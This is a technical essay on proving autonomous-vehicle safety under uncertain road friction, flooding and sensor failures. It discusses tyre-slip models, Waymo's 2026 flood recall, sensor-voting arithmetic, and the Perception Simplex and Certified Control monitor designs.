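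Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction*, simulated a car driving round a 2.4 km circuit as fast as its controller's friction value allowed. After a short dry stretch, the friction coefficient dropped to 0.3, and later sections ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. A controller that assumed 1.0 throughout crashed 200 m into the lap, and one that assumed 0.6, a typical wet-road value, crashed 62 m further on. A controller that assumed 0.3 finished in 202.7 seconds, 32 percent longer than the 153.2 seconds taken by one that kept adjusting its estimate while driving.

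Caution would probably be a bigger drawback in traffic, since the circuit had no other cars on it and caution only slowed the car down. The cautious controller assumed a friction of 0.3, which happened to be the lowest value on the track. On Navin and colleagues' bare ice, where friction was 0.09, it would have overestimated its grip.

Assuming a worst case that is only very likely to hold doesn't solve this either. Koopman and colleagues say that doing so "simply buries the problem", because the proof then depends on an unstated probability. They prefer separate limits for separate conditions, with low speed as the fallback when the conditions are unclear. At 20 km/h, a car on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 stops in about 16 m.

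## Can a car know how slippery the road is before it brakes?

Setting different braking limits for different conditions works only if the car can detect the current conditions. A car can measure friction well by braking until its tyres are close to sliding, but that is too late for a warning. Before that point, the controller has to infer the grip from the weather, the look of the road, small differences in wheel speed or data from other vehicles.

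### Why gentle driving reveals so little

Slip, the amount by which a braked wheel lags behind a freely rolling one, is a fraction of the car's speed:

s = (v − r ω) / v

Here v is the car's speed, r is the rolling radius of the tyre and ω (omega) is how fast the wheel turns, in radians per second. Slip is zero for a freely rolling wheel and 100 percent for a locked one.

Engineers often explain how slip produces force with the brush model, which treats the tread as a row of rubber bristles. Each bristle meets the road at the front of the contact patch, bends as the patch moves over it and lifts off at the rear. Under gentle braking hardly any bristles slide, so the force depends on how stiff they are. As the car brakes harder, the bristles at the rear start to slide, and the sliding spreads forwards until it covers the whole patch. Only then does the braking force equal the friction limit.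 In a common version of the model, the braking force divided by the load on the tyre is

f = μ [ 1 − (1 − c s / (3μ))³ ]

until the slip reaches 3μ/c. Beyond that, f stays at μ. The constant c is the stiffness of the tyre. When the slip is very small the formula reduces to f ≈ c s, and the friction coefficient drops out.

The table gives the slip needed for different rates of braking, assuming a stiffness of 15. At that stiffness, full sliding on a dry road begins at 16 percent slip, which is within the range Bullas and colleagues give for peak grip.

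| Braking | μ = 0.8 | μ = 0.5 | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05g | 0.34% | 0.35% | 0.35% | 0.41% |
| 0.1g | 0.70% | 0.72% | 0.76% | 2% (limit) |
| 0.2g | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | impossible |
| 0.3g | 2.3% | 2.6% | 6% (limit) | impossible |
| 0.5g | 4.5% | 10% (limit) | impossible | impossible |

At 0.05g, tyre slip on dry asphalt and on packed snow differs by about 0.013 percentage points. At 25 m/s, that changes the wheel speed by 3 millimetres per second, the same effect as an error of 0.04 mm in the tyre's radius. The stiffness of real tyres does vary slightly with the surface, and some estimators use this. But stiffness also changes with pressure, temperature and wear, and in this model a tyre 4 percent softer than expected produces the same reading on dry asphalt as a normal tyre on packed snow.

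Gentle driving gives only a lower limit on friction. If a car brakes at 0.2g without its wheels starting to slide, the friction coefficient under its tyres was at least 0.2. A car cruising at 90 km/h needs a driving force of only two or three percent of its weight, so a long uneventful drive on a straight motorway shows little more than that the road is less slippery than the worst ice.

### Measuring grip through the tyres

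The methods differ in which piece of road they cover and how old their information is.

| Method | What it measures | Road it covers | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel slip | Wheel speeds, car speed and braking or driving force | The last few metres driven | A fraction of a second, once the tyres are working hard |
| Steering forces | The torque that tries to straighten the front wheels | Under the front tyres, in bends | As for wheel slip |
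| Tyre-mounted sensor | Vibration and bending of the tread | Under that tyre | One turn of the wheel, about 0.08 s at 25 m/s |
| Short test braking | Deceleration and slip during a brief, hard stop | Under the tyres | The length of the test, perhaps 0.3 s |
| Camera | The appearance of the surface | Tens of metres ahead | A fraction of a second |
| Infrared sensor | Light reflected by water, ice and dry road | Usually close to the car | A fraction of a second |
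| Weather data | Temperature, rain and snow | A district or a whole region | Minutes to hours |
| Other vehicles | Slip and anti-lock braking at a known place | Any road that a reporting car has used | The time since that car passed |

A slip estimator fits a curve like the one above to the measured slip and force, and finds the friction value μ at which the curve would flatten. This works well once the measurements reach the bend in the curve, but on the straight part many values of μ fit the data equally well.

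Steering can give an earlier signal. In a bend, the front tyres point slightly away from their direction of travel, and the road exerts a torque that acts to straighten them. The electric power steering can measure this torque. In the brush model, it peaks when the sideways force is only 58 percent of the friction limit, then falls, so the controller can detect the fall before the car slides. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, a car at 25 m/s reaches this peak in a gentle bend of 1,100 m radius. On dry asphalt, it would have to corner at 0.46g, which would be uncomfortable for passengers. Steering is therefore much better at detecting ice than at confirming that a road is dry, and it can't do either on a straight road.

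Some experimental tyres have an accelerometer fixed to the inside of the tread. It records a jolt when that part of the tread meets the road and another when it leaves, and the signal between them changes with load, water and sliding. This gives one reading per turn of the wheel, about twelve a second at 25 m/s. Although the accelerometer is closer to the contact patch than any other sensor on the car, its signal, like theirs, contains little direct information about the friction limit when no part of the patch is sliding.

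The car could also test the friction by braking briefly. Braking at 0.5g for 0.3 seconds from 25 m/s takes about 7 m and slows the car by 1.5 m/s. If the wheels don't slide, the friction coefficient there was at least 0.5. To confirm 0.8, the car has to brake at 0.8g, and doing that every few hundred metres would be unpleasant for passengers and dangerous for whoever is behind. A car with separate motors on its two axles could brake with one axle while driving with the other, which loads the tyres heavily while keeping the speed constant. On ice, however, the test itself might make one axle slide.

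Recent research has not removed the need to work the tyres hard to estimate friction. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) presents an estimator that uses an inertial sensor, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and the commands sent to the car. It needs neither a tyre model nor training data. To find the true friction of each test surface, the researchers attached a force gauge at the car's centre of mass and pulled until the car slipped, 45 times in all. They compared the estimates with these values and reported the mean absolute error (the average size of the mistake) and the mean relative error (the same quantity divided by the true friction). Neither measure limits how large a single overestimate can be. The method suits racing because racing cars often drive at the edge of their grip.

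*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) describes FrictionMap, an algorithm that stores friction estimates along the path a car has driven. It uses a simple model of the car's motion and accepts a reading only when the slip exceeds a threshold. The tests were simulations on perfectly level ground, with aggressive driving and abrupt changes in friction. The researchers chose these conditions because every method they compared needs high slip to identify friction. They leave open whether FrictionMap would work on data from normal driving. Zhou and colleagues' adaptive controller also benefited from aggressive driving, since it drove its simulated circuit as fast as its friction estimate allowed. Neither result is strong evidence that these methods would work in a robotaxi that usually brakes gently and then suddenly needs full grip.

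### Looking at the road ahead

A camera can estimate how slippery the road is before the tyres reach it, which is very useful even if the estimate is crude. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) on dry asphalt with ice ahead. If it can detect the ice only through its tyres, it will already be on the ice at full speed when it does. With a half-second response and braking at 0.8g, the car needs about 50 m to slow to 20 km/h, which is slow enough to stop on the ice. If the camera recognises the ice from further away than that, the car can do all of this slowing on the dry asphalt.

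The usual approach is to train a neural network to sort road images into classes such as dry, wet, snow and ice. Distant stretches of road are harder to classify because they take up so little of the image. From a camera 1.5 m above the ground, one metre of road 50 m away covers a vertical angle of only about 0.03 degrees, which may be a single row of pixels. Darkness and glare also make classification harder, and thin clear ice can look just like a wet road.

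Infrared sensors handle that last case better. Water and ice absorb infrared light at slightly different wavelengths, so a sensor that compares the reflections can tell them apart and estimate the layer's thickness. But it works best when it is pointed steeply down at the road, usually at a spot close to the car.

Researchers usually score classifiers by the share of images they label correctly. Even a perfect classifier would not give the controller a friction coefficient, because each label covers the whole range of friction measured on that kind of surface. A controller that has only the label must plan for the lowest value in that range.

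### Weather data and other cars

Weather data gives the earliest warning of a slippery road. Roadside stations measure the temperature and wetness of the road, and forecasts cover the next hours or days. An operator can use this data to lower speeds or keep cars off the road before the first one slips. But stations can be many kilometres apart, and a shaded bridge between two of them may freeze while the road on either side stays wet.

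Reports from other cars fill some of these gaps. If a car's anti-lock brakes come on at 0.15g, the cars behind have a warning about that exact place. A report of hard braking without sliding is just as useful, because a car that brakes at 0.6g shows that the friction there was at least 0.6 for its tyres at that moment. A fleet with identical tyres can combine these reports and keep the highest one as its lower bound, though the bound becomes unreliable as soon as the temperature drops or rain begins. Most cars brake gently most of the time, so even a busy road may produce few informative reports.

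### Why a proof needs a lower bound

The proof assumes that the car can brake at a_min,brake or harder. An estimate of the most likely friction can't guarantee this. An estimator whose errors are equally likely in either direction overestimates the grip half the time, and even a 10 percent overestimate can cause a collision. The controller needs a lower bound, μ_low, on the friction everywhere between the car and the place where it would stop. It can then calculate a_min,brake from μ_low and the slope of the road.

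A safe lower bound on friction can be well below the estimate, even when the average error is small. Suppose an estimator has a mean absolute error of 0.05, and its errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. To reduce the chance of overestimating to one in a thousand, the controller has to subtract 0.19 from each estimate. For one in a million, it has to subtract 0.30.

| Estimate | Lower bound, 1 in 1,000 | Lower bound, 1 in 1,000,000 |
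|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.11 | about zero |

At 25 m/s on a dry road, the stricter bound increases the braking distance from 40 m to 64 m, which is tolerable. On packed snow, it leaves no usable braking at all. The bell curve is also an optimistic assumption, because the worst errors come from events such as an invisible patch of ice, and these can be far more common than a curve fitted to ordinary errors would predict.

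Engineers can avoid averages by setting a limit on each sensor's error and keeping every friction value that is consistent with the readings. The lowest remaining value is a guaranteed lower bound, provided the limits on the sensor errors are correct. In the brush model example, a car braking at 0.05g on dry asphalt, with slip measurements accurate to 0.05 of a percentage point, could rule out only friction values below about 0.13, so it would have to drive as slowly as if the road were icy.

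The lower bound on friction must also hold for the road ahead, but tyre measurements describe only the road already driven. To connect the two, the car needs either a camera that shows the same surface continuing or a report from a car that was there recently. Relying on either is a further assumption, which can fail. If the controller has several lower bounds and all of them are certain, it can safely use the highest. If any of them might be wrong, using the lowest is safer, but one faulty sensor could then slow the car unnecessarily.

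A car that follows other traffic also needs an upper bound on the grip of the car in front. An estimator that reports a single number provides neither bound.

### What operators say they do in snow and rain

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, described its approach to winter in an October 2025 blog post, *Creating an all-weather Driver*. According to the post, its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and makes further inferences from how other road users behave. When the system detects lower traction, it adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also shares its measurements with the rest of the fleet in its city. Waymo therefore combines at least three of the methods above: cameras and other sensors for the road ahead, the car's own motion for the road beneath it, and reports from other cars.

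Waymo says it trained and tested the system over tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions, including in upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Engineers also made cars lose traction on ice at closed test tracks and simulated rarer events. The snow mileage is small compared with the more than 100 million autonomous miles the company cites for its whole system. Waymo's post gives no error rates for telling ice from wet road and no lower bound on friction, so outsiders can't judge whether the system's braking adjustments would satisfy a proof.

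Waymo has been slow to promise service in snow. In September 2026 it opened driverless rides in Denver, which gets about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year. Nashville, its coldest city until then, gets less than five. The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa* notes that the company didn't say whether the cars would drive in snow. In KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (2026), Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said it remains to be seen whether the cars are safer there in bad weather. Waymo began testing in Detroit in October without a person at the wheel, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). In late November it was still testing in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

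For rain, Waymo relies on weather information as well as on the car. It told AccuWeather that it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions. It said its cars can handle heavy rain, but that it may pause service when flash flooding is possible (*Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, which is at an earlier stage, chose Houston as a test city partly for its heavy rain and urban flooding, and planned to begin with human drivers mapping the streets (ABC Color, *Waymo estrena robotaxis en tres nuevas ciudades de EE.UU*, 2026).

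### The San Antonio flood

On the night of 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, Texas, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and the water carried it into Salado Creek. Crews recovered it four days later. On 4 April, another empty Waymo in the city had got stuck in high water at a junction and had to be pulled out, WPXI (2026) reported. During an earlier storm in Phoenix, in September, some of the company's cars got stuck in floodwater with passengers inside, though nobody was hurt, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*.

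Waymo described the April accident in a recall filing with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit when it detected water that it might not be able to cross, and it drove on at reduced speed. The filing describes the defect as affecting cars on faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. It doesn't explain why the software behaved this way.

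The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and the company estimated that all of them had the defect. Its safety board decided on the recall on 24 April, but Waymo had already introduced interim limits on the day of the accident. It used weather-based controls and map changes to bar the cars from driving when and where there was a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo owned every recalled car, so it could apply the limits to the whole fleet that day.

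These limits narrowed the operational design domain but deferred a fix to how the software decides whether to drive into water. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA said the final remedy was still being developed and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

The interim limits failed in Atlanta on 20 May. Waymo told CBS News the rain fell so fast that an empty car stopped in deep water in Midtown before the National Weather Service had issued any warning (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*). Journalist Rachael Knudsen, who was riding in another Waymo that day, said her car got through one pool of water and then hit another without slowing as much as she expected. Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. A limit that depends on weather alerts can't take effect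 before an alert arrives, and water can collect in a dip in the road within minutes.

### Recognising water and judging its depth

The San Antonio car detected the water but mistakenly treated it as something to drive through slowly. Slowing down makes sense on a wet road because it shortens the braking distance, but it doesn't help in deep water, which can lift the tyres off the road.

The braking formula shows how. Water pushes up on the car with a force equal to the weight of the water it displaces, and this reduces the load on the tyres. If the car has mass m and displaces a mass m_w of water, its greatest deceleration on a level road falls to

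a = μ g (1 − m_w / m)

If a 2,000 kg car has a watertight floor of 8 m², each centimetre of water above the floor takes 80 kg of load off the tyres. At 12.5 cm the tyres have lost half their load and half their grip, and at 25 cm the car floats. Real cars leak, which delays this a little, but a current also pushes them sideways. The friction coefficient may be the same throughout, so an excellent friction estimator would have reported a usable road surface under the water in Salado Creek's flood even though the car could not have braked.

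Cameras and lidar mostly measure the water's surface, not the road underneath. In *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (WSB-TV, 2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech says that cars generally lack the equipment to measure a puddle's depth and struggle to estimate it. If a stored map records the road's height, the software could calculate the maximum depth by subtracting the height of the road's lowest point from its height at the water's edge. But this assumes that the road is still there, and AccuWeather points out that water that looks shallow can hide washed-out pavement or a stalled vehicle.

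A controller that can't determine the depth of standing water could stop for all of it, but it would then often stop for puddles. It would also have to detect the water from at least 45 m away at 40 mph, which is roughly the stopping distance on wet asphalt with a friction coefficient of 0.45 and a half-second response. In early May a Waymo in Austin stopped at water on North Lamar and blocked traffic, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. Stopping is the right decision when the depth is unknown, but an operator can't run a taxi service in a rainy city if its cars stop at every large puddle.

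RSS, whose safety proof covers planning, can keep a car from hitting an obstacle, but it counts water as an obstacle only if other software has classified it as one. If the sensing system classifies a creek as an open lane with a wet surface, the controller can follow every distance rule and still drive into the water.

Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September 2026, after a five-month pause. It had adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain and updated the software that detects floodwater and chooses a route in response, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). The change to how the cars respond probably matters more for the April accident, since detection had worked that night. The company still takes its cars off the road when it expects flooding. It suspended its Bay Area service at four in the morning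 on 23 November, ahead of more storms, a few days after several cars had stalled in heavy rain in San Francisco.

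## What happens when sensors fail or miss something?

The San Antonio car detected the water but responded badly. In other cases, a car's sensing system misses a danger or reports one that doesn't exist.

### Four ways for sensing to go wrong

Sometimes a sensor stops sending data, perhaps because a cable has broken or a lidar's motor has seized. This is the easiest failure to handle, since the computer can detect it within a fraction of a second.

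A degraded sensor still sends data, but the data is worse. This can happen when dirt covers part of a lens, a lorry throws up spray, low sun dazzles a camera, or a knock leaves a camera pointing in a slightly different direction. This loss of calibration is hard to notice because the picture stays sharp. A camera can estimate the distance to a lorry from how far below the horizon its wheels meet the road. For a camera 1.5 m above a level road, a lorry 50 m away meets the road 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If a knock has tilted the camera by 0.2 degrees, the software may compute 57 m.

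A working sensor can also measure inaccurately, especially at long range. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, note that distance errors grow in proportion to distance for lidar, but with the square of the distance for stereo cameras, which compare the views from two lenses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why even a small relative error can matter, using the example of a stopped vehicle 150 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s. A sideways error of 5 m is less than 3.5 percent of the distance, but it can make the stopped vehicle appear to be on the roadside when it is in the car's lane. If it is in the lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately.

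Finally, the perception software may misinterpret a correct signal. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes of cars under automated control for which investigators had published reports. In three, the system failed to detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, the software kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. Bansal and colleagues caution that these failures didn't necessarily cause the crashes.

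Any of these faults can give the controller a wrong description of the road. The description may omit a real object (a miss), include one that doesn't exist (a ghost), put an object in the wrong place or misinterpret it, for example by getting a traffic light's colour wrong. The next section covers mistakes about lanes and closures. For other road users, the effect on the proof depends on whether the error produces a miss or a ghost.

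### How a miss and a ghost break the proof

If the sensing system misses a vehicle, the controller doesn't compute a gap to it and never begins the proper response. It may even accelerate, because its description shows an empty lane.

The harm caused by a missed detection depends on when the miss ends. With the values from the dry-road example, a car travelling at 25 m/s needs 57.5 m to stop for a stationary lorry. If it misses the lorry for a second at a distance of 150 m, it still has room to stop. If it first detects the lorry at 40 m, it hits the lorry at about 60 km/h, even though the controller then does everything RSS requires.

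Braking for a ghost does not contradict the theorem, because the car brakes within its permitted limits and a driver behind who keeps the RSS safe distance can also stop. But many drivers follow more closely than that. Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the driver behind leaves a one-second gap and takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both cars brake at 0.8g. The rear car hits the front one at a closing speed of 42 km/h, even though the front car obeyed every RSS distance rule.

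Ghost braking happens on real roads, though its danger is hard to judge. In July 2026, US regulators closed an inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because they had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Another inquiry, into certain Freightliner trucks, has been open since May 2023. It began with 18 complaints that trucks had braked automatically with no obstacle on the road, in some cases stopping completely in a travel lane. *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line about delayed rules for automatic brakes, reports that truckers have blamed false alarms on overpass shadows and on guardrails in bends. These are driver-assistance systems, not verified controllers, but a proof about planning would not have prevented such false alarms.

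Engineers can reduce ghosts (detections of objects that aren't there) by requiring more evidence before the software reports an object. That also makes the software more likely to miss real objects, so tuning a single detector can't eliminate both errors.

### Can three sensing systems outvote an error?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of less than one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours of driving, the same rate they set for fatal accidents. It would take 3.3 million cars a year to record that much driving.

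The proposed solution is to build three subsystems on different technologies, such as cameras, lidar and radar. Each one decides separately whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. The table shows how the voting rule matters when each subsystem has a one in 100,000 chance per hour of a miss and the same chance of a ghost, and all errors are independent.

| The car treats a situation as dangerous if | Chance of a miss per hour | Chance of a ghost per hour |
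|---|---|---|
| at least one subsystem reports danger | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| at least two report danger | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| all three report danger | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Only the majority rule keeps both kinds of error rare.

Real errors may not be independent, so the argument includes a factor c for how strongly they coincide. If each of two subsystems has a probability of at most p of missing a danger, the chance that both miss it is at most

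P(both miss) ≤ c p²

With c = 1, joint misses are no more common than they would be by chance, while with c = 100 they can be up to a hundred times as common. The same limit applies to ghosts.

The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. Three subsystems make three pairs, so adding up the pairs gives

P(majority misses) ≤ 3 c p²

A majority ghost has the same upper limit. The chance of either mistake is therefore at most

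P(miss or ghost) ≤ 6 c p²

For p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Developers could then validate each subsystem separately with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, which roughly 330 cars could collect in a year.

The argument is mathematically sound, but it sets a high standard for each subsystem. A radar-only system and a camera-only system would each have to average 100,000 hours between missed dangers. The data required is also somewhat more than 1/p. To be 95 percent sure that an error occurs less than once in 100,000 hours, a developer needs about 300,000 hours without an error.

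The bigger problem is c, because at p = 10⁻⁵ the system meets the target only if c is below about 1.7. With c = 100, the limit rises to 6 × 10⁻⁸, sixty times the target. Each subsystem would then have to make about one-eighth as many errors to meet the target.

To measure c directly, testers would run the subsystems together and count how often two of them make the same mistake at once. The target requires fewer than one such joint error in a billion hours, and confirming that with 95 percent confidence takes about three billion hours of driving without a joint error. Testing the complete sensing system without the voting argument would take just as much driving. A test of 300,000 hours without a joint error would still be consistent with c = 100,000, the value for subsystems that always fail together.

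The hourly calculation overestimates how often random errors cause a joint failure, because it counts any two errors in the same hour, even though two random errors that each last a second would hardly ever overlap. But a shared cause such as fog can degrade two sensors for the same ten minutes.

### Do cameras, lidar and radar fail together?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend a small c with physical reasoning but give no measurements. Radar works well in bad weather but can make errors around irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have trouble in bad weather but are unlikely to be affected by metal. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the researchers argue that the errors differ. A camera may miss an object, while lidar may report a ghost because its light reflects off particles in the air. Since the vote counts misses and ghosts separately, these two errors don't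 add up to a majority. The researchers also expect lidar's false alarms to make the car drive slowly in fog, which would make an unnecessary stop less dangerous.

This reasoning is plausible for camera and radar but weaker for camera and lidar. Bansal and colleagues point out that dust, smoke and fog can produce false early echoes and can absorb the beam so that no echo returns. The false echoes cause ghosts, and the lost ones cause misses, possibly of the same object that the camera misses. As a rule of thumb, they divide lidar's range by 10 in haze and by 100 in dense fog. This probably exaggerates the loss, because it ignores how echoes weaken with distance even in clear air. If I include that effect and read their fog value as a rate per kilometre, a lidar with a range of 75 m in clear air still reaches about 47 m in fog. That is less than the 57.5 m that a car travelling at 25 m/s needs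 to stop in the dry-road example.

Bad weather can produce a large c even when the sensors don't affect each other at all. Suppose every subsystem errs only in bad weather, which makes up a fraction f of driving hours, and suppose the errors are independent within those hours. Each subsystem's error rate in bad weather is then p/f, and the chance that a given pair errs together is

f × (p/f)² = p²/f

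So c = 1/f. If all the errors fall in the worst 1 percent of driving, c is 100. To keep c below 1.7, the errors would have to be spread over at least 60 percent of driving. An unaffected radar helps, but if the camera-lidar pair has c = 100 and the other two pairs have c = 1, the limit on majority misses alone is still about 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the target.

Given this calculation, developers could also use an easier test, in which they record far more driving in fog, spray and low sun than an ordinary car would encounter and measure joint errors separately for each condition. But this covers only the conditions they think of.

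Subsystems can also fail together for reasons unrelated to weather. They may share a power supply or a clock, or use neural networks trained on examples that the same people labelled. If none of those examples shows a lorry lying on its side, the camera network and the lidar network may both fail to recognise one. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) warns that a second, different implementation adds less confidence than engineers often assume.

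### Perception Simplex: checking a neural network with geometry

Another approach is to check the perception software with a simpler program whose limits engineers can work out. In Bansal and colleagues' design, Perception Simplex, ordinary self-driving software with neural networks drives the car. A separate safety layer looks for obstacles in the lidar data and brakes if the main software has missed one the car might hit.

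The safety layer uses an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering to detect obstacles. A rotating lidar has a stack of lasers, each tilted at a different angle, so in any one direction it measures a column of points that starts on the road near the car and extends outwards. The algorithm computes the slope between neighbouring points, which is close to zero on flat road and close to vertical on the back of a car. If the slope jumps by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm treats that point and those above it as an obstacle, without needing to recognise what the obstacle is.

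Bansal and colleagues used the angles of the lasers to calculate the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect at each distance. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, the minimum height was under half a metre everywhere within its 75 m range. At 75 m, the obstacle must also be at least about 17 cm wide.

A guaranteed detection range gives a maximum safe speed:

v_safe = √( (a L)² + 2 a D ) − a L

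where a is the car's deceleration, L is the longest computing delay, and D is the guaranteed detection range minus a safety margin. Below this speed, the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle that the main software has missed, as long as the lidar model's conditions hold.

In the simulator, the limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), with a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s. This gives a stopping distance of only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m. The delay is also optimistic, since Depth Clustering alone takes about 0.04 s on the small onboard computer mentioned in the paper. With a total delay of half a second, the limit falls to 52 km/h, and on a wet road with a friction coefficient of 0.45 it falls to 42 km/h. A guarantee about sensing therefore also depends on correct assumptions about braking.

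Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo data. Of the 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. The automatic comparison matched 7,402 of these, and the researchers checked the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. In 153 cases the human-made label was too large or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two.

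That is encouraging, but many of the labels show the same vehicle in successive frames, so the test contains far fewer than 7,565 independent encounters. It also provides little evidence about low debris, because most of the labelled obstacles were road users.

They then ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle in the car's path. The car started 10 to 100 m away, at 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of the runs, they deleted obstacles from the main software's output. Below the speed limit, these runs had the same outcomes as when the car braked from the start. Above it, they ended in crashes more often.

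The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road or a car that pulls out. It also assumes that light returns to the sensor from every solid surface within range, which fog or a very dark or transparent object can prevent. The proof limits missed obstacles but not false alarms, because the model leaves out the parts of the algorithm that suppress them. A safety layer that brakes hard for every false alarm could cause rear-end crashes.

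### Certified Control: demanding evidence that the road is clear

Jackson and colleagues doubt that a simple checker with its own perception can work well enough. They want a checker to be simple enough to verify, to leave the car alone when the road is clear, and to intervene whenever there is real danger. Snow makes it hard to meet all three requirements. A checker that counts snowflakes as obstacles stops the car for no reason, but a crude filter that removes them may also remove a motorcycle. A filter good enough to avoid both errors would be too complicated to verify.

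The Certified Control design leaves the filtering to the main controller, which nobody has to verify. Before the car may continue, the controller must give a small monitor a certificate consisting of selected lidar points as evidence that the way ahead is clear. Each lidar unit signs its data cryptographically, so the controller can choose points but can't invent them.

The monitor makes three checks:

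1. No point in the certificate is closer than the car's stopping distance.
2. The points extend across the full width and height of the lane ahead.
3. The gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a set limit.

Each point shows that the laser beam had a clear path at least that far. If the points are close enough together, no obstacle that is both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance. The controller can remove the points from a few scattered snowflakes and still leave the rest dense enough, but if it wrongly removes the points on a fallen branch, it leaves a hole, and the monitor rejects the certificate.

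Jackson and colleagues tried this on a remote-controlled car at one-tenth scale, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti. When they altered the controller to filter out the cables too, the monitor stopped the car. The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. Most of those 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 generate the certificate, but a conventional design would have to trust the libraries as well. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automated solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 lidar points.

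The experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it used confetti in front of a model car, which is weak evidence about how the mechanism would perform on a motorway in a blizzard. Heavy snow could leave so few usable points that the monitor would stop the car even on a clear road. A tall, thin pole can fit between the points, and a paper bag leaves the same hole as a rock. The monitor also depends on the lidar and brakes working properly and on receiving the correct stopping distance. A signature proves that a measurement came from the sensor, but not that the sensor was clean or correctly calibrated.

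Both designs reduce the amount of perception software that must be correct for a safety proof to hold. Perception Simplex can report an obstacle that the neural network missed, but it must interpret the lidar data itself. Certified Control avoids most of that interpretation, but it stops the car whenever the controller can't produce a good certificate.

### Allowing for sensing errors in the proof

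If engineers know how large a measurement error can be, they can allow for it in the safe distance. In the dry-road example, the rear car needed a gap of 22.1 m. Suppose its sensors can overstate the gap by up to 5 percent plus 10 cm, the tolerance in Bansal and colleagues' tests, and can overstate the front car's speed by 1 m/s. If the front car is really travelling at 24 m/s, its stopping distance is 2.8 m shorter, so the rear car needs a gap of 24.9 m. To keep the proof valid, the controller must therefore treat any measured gap below 26.2 m as unsafe, which is only about 4 m more than the original gap.

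A miss has no such limit. If the front car is missing from the description, the controller has no measured gap to add a margin to.

A conservative perception model assigns probabilities to missed objects. Engineers test how often the perception system detects an object at various distances and in various conditions, then build a model that detects objects no more reliably than the test results support. They verify the controller with this model in place of the real perception software. If the real software performs at least as well as the model, and if better detection never makes the car less safe, the calculated crash probability is an upper limit. The second condition can fail, for example when a sudden late detection triggers hard braking in front of a vehicle following closely.

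The main difficulty is that errors in successive frames are related. Suppose a camera system misses a stopped lorry in 50 of 1,000 test frames, which gives a cautious estimate of about 6 percent for its miss rate. If the frames were independent, the chance of five misses in a row would be less than one in a million. But a lorry that is hard to recognise in one frame is usually just as hard to recognise a tenth of a second later. If all 50 misses came from the same lorry, the five-frame miss rate could be nearly as high as the single-frame rate. The model therefore has to cover whole encounters with an object, and tests contain far fewer encounters than frames.

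### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

A US investigation of Tesla shows that a car can crash when its sensors degrade and its software doesn't detect the problem. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes but requires human supervision. A verified controller that received the same description of the road would have had the same problem, though these crashes don't show that a safety proof failed, because FSD is not a verified controller.

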